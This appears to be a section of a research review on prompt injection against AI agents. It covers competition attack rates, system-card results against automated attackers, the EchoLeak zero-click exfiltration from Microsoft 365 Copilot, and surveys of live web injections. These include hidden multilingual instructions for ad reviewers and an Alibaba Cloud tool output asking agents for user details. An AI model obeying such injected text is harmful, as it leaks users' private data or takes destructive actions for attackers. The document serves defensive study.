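More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Across 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. That accounts for about a tenth of the variation in success rates, and with so few models it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

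Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones did resist better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than capability.

### What the participants knew

The participants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They could read the whole conversation up to the injection, including the tools the agent had used, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. In the email scenario, an outsider would have to guess that the inbox contained a message about a deadline, and might also need its identification number. The organisers had also asked the developers to turn off any separate filters that normally screen for attacks.

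In other ways, the participants were more restricted. They had only one turn, so they couldn't send a second email in response to what the agent did. They also had to cause the action the organisers had chosen, while a criminal could pick whichever profitable action was easiest.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable with respect to the attackers' knowledge. But the rates average over participants of very different skill, and a few of them disproportionately influenced the results, so an expert with the same knowledge could do better than the average.

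The realism of the scenarios may also have affected the results. The coding scenarios had the lowest attack success rate. They used transcripts from real coding agents, whereas a language model simulated some of the tool output in the other scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the real transcripts look more like the data developers use for safety training. If so, agents in everyday use may be somewhat harder to hijack than the tool-use results suggest.

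### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which it published in September, gives results on this benchmark and on several other tests. The rates depend heavily on who is attacking and how many attempts they get:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios with a success |
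|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed attacks from competitions | up to 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Coding | Automated | 200 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding | Stronger automated | 200 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, with injection probes | Stronger automated | 200 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | Automated | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | Attacks found on an older Claude model | 10 | 2.6% | 10 of 110 |
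| Web browsing, with all safeguards | Attacks found on an older Claude model | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The probes inspect tool output for injected instructions before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, the safeguards also include a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The comparison leaves out models that participants had attacked in the competitions, because the attacks might be tailored to them. It still measures resistance only to known attacks, and Anthropic warns that such tests can give a false sense of security.

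The coding results confirm that warning. The automated attacker, a Gray Swan system called Shade, combines search and reinforcement learning with ideas from people. Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on a wider range of attacks, then ran both versions on the same 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, the original succeeded 2.7% of the time and the stronger version 90.9%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had reported no successful attacks on this model in 129 browsing scenarios. Those tests used a different attacker, and evidently revealed little about the model's resistance in coding. The same article notes that OpenAI had admitted that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

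The 56.9% for Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret, because Fable 5.1 didn't answer most of the requests. When Anthropic's filters for cybersecurity and biology block a request, an older model answers it instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was on one of those. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks too, since the filters determined which requests reached it. For the user, it makes no difference which model followed the attacker's instructions.

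Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it used for the evaluation. Few outsiders would know a victim's task that well or get 200 attempts at it without somebody noticing, unless they practised on their own copy of the product.

The most vulnerable setting also changes from one test to the next. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted every attack in a coding environment but was vulnerable when it operated a graphical interface. There, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. Fable 5.1 had the opposite pattern. A company choosing a model for an agent would need results from tests of its own kind of agent against a recent attacker.

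### EchoLeak and other demonstrations

Researchers have also hijacked finished products. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider with no account on the company's systems could steal data by sending a single email, without the user clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injections and its filter for removing suspicious links.

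Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that researchers had already found attacks of the same kind as EchoLeak in a dozen products. As in Fu and colleagues' attacks on LeChat and ChatGLM, the assistant puts private data in a web address that delivers it to the attacker. Willison points out that such an attack needs private data, text from an untrusted source, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three stops the leak, even if the model still obeys the injection.

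The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 on a standard ten-point scale. Microsoft had fixed it by June 2025, and there was no evidence of malicious use. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration, but it was more realistic than the competition because the target was a commercial product with its defences switched on.

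In July 2026, Constantin (2026) described in *AI agent security* how four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. One attack worked by poisoning an agent's memory.

### Injections on live web pages

Other people have planted injections without telling the companies involved. Google searched for phrases typical of injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. A language model then classified the results, and people checked them. Most of the suspicious text came from articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mostly pranks, instructions meant to improve AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away.

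Google found only a few injections that tried to steal data, and these were much simpler than the attacks researchers had already published. Some pages told agents to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't say how many there were. The archive also leaves out most social media.

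Khodayari analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and found injections on about 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. A few recurring templates accounted for most of them. In 5,200 controlled tests with 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and this highest rate was for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Keeping the page's structure lowered the rate, apparently because it helps a model tell what role each passage plays.

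Criminals wrote at least some of the injections. In *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden instructions for an automated reviewer to approve the advertisement. The scammers used tiny or transparent text, several kinds of encoding and several languages, so that if a filter caught one copy, another might get through. Unit 42 also found a page promoting a phishing site that imitated a betting company, and injections with instructions to buy a subscription or delete a database.

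None of these surveys measured how many agents obeyed. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of an injection fooling a working advertisement checker. It rates an attack's severity by what the attacker wanted, because it can seldom see which attacks succeed. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that the attacks fail. If an injection meets both of the competition's conditions, the victim sees an ordinary reply and has no sign of an attack to report.

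The injections in these accounts also appear to be handwritten. Unit 42 found mainly persuasive wording, such as claims of special authority or instructions disguised as security updates. Nothing in the descriptions of EchoLeak or the web surveys suggests optimiser-computed strings, although researchers have used such strings successfully on commercial products. Google's method would probably have missed them, because it began by searching for familiar phrases, which a computed string need not contain. Attackers have little reason to compute strings while ordinary wording can still exploit most agents. That may change, because criminals had begun to develop injection tools aimed at AI agents by August 2026, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

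The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports an injection delivered through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. A developer was using an AI agent to run ordinary queries through the tool, and some returned a long English text addressed to the agent instead of the normal answers. The text contained a request for the user's login name and email address, the computer's public IP address, and the agent's task and operating instructions, none of which was necessary for the queries.

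Alibaba Cloud said the text was a security measure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop returning such measures as prompts. The developer supplied no data, and there is no evidence that any agent did, though the company hasn't said whether it received any. The developer's checks suggest the text came from Alibaba Cloud's own servers, since the connection had a valid certificate. An agent that trusted everything from a verified provider would have had no reason to treat the request as an attack.
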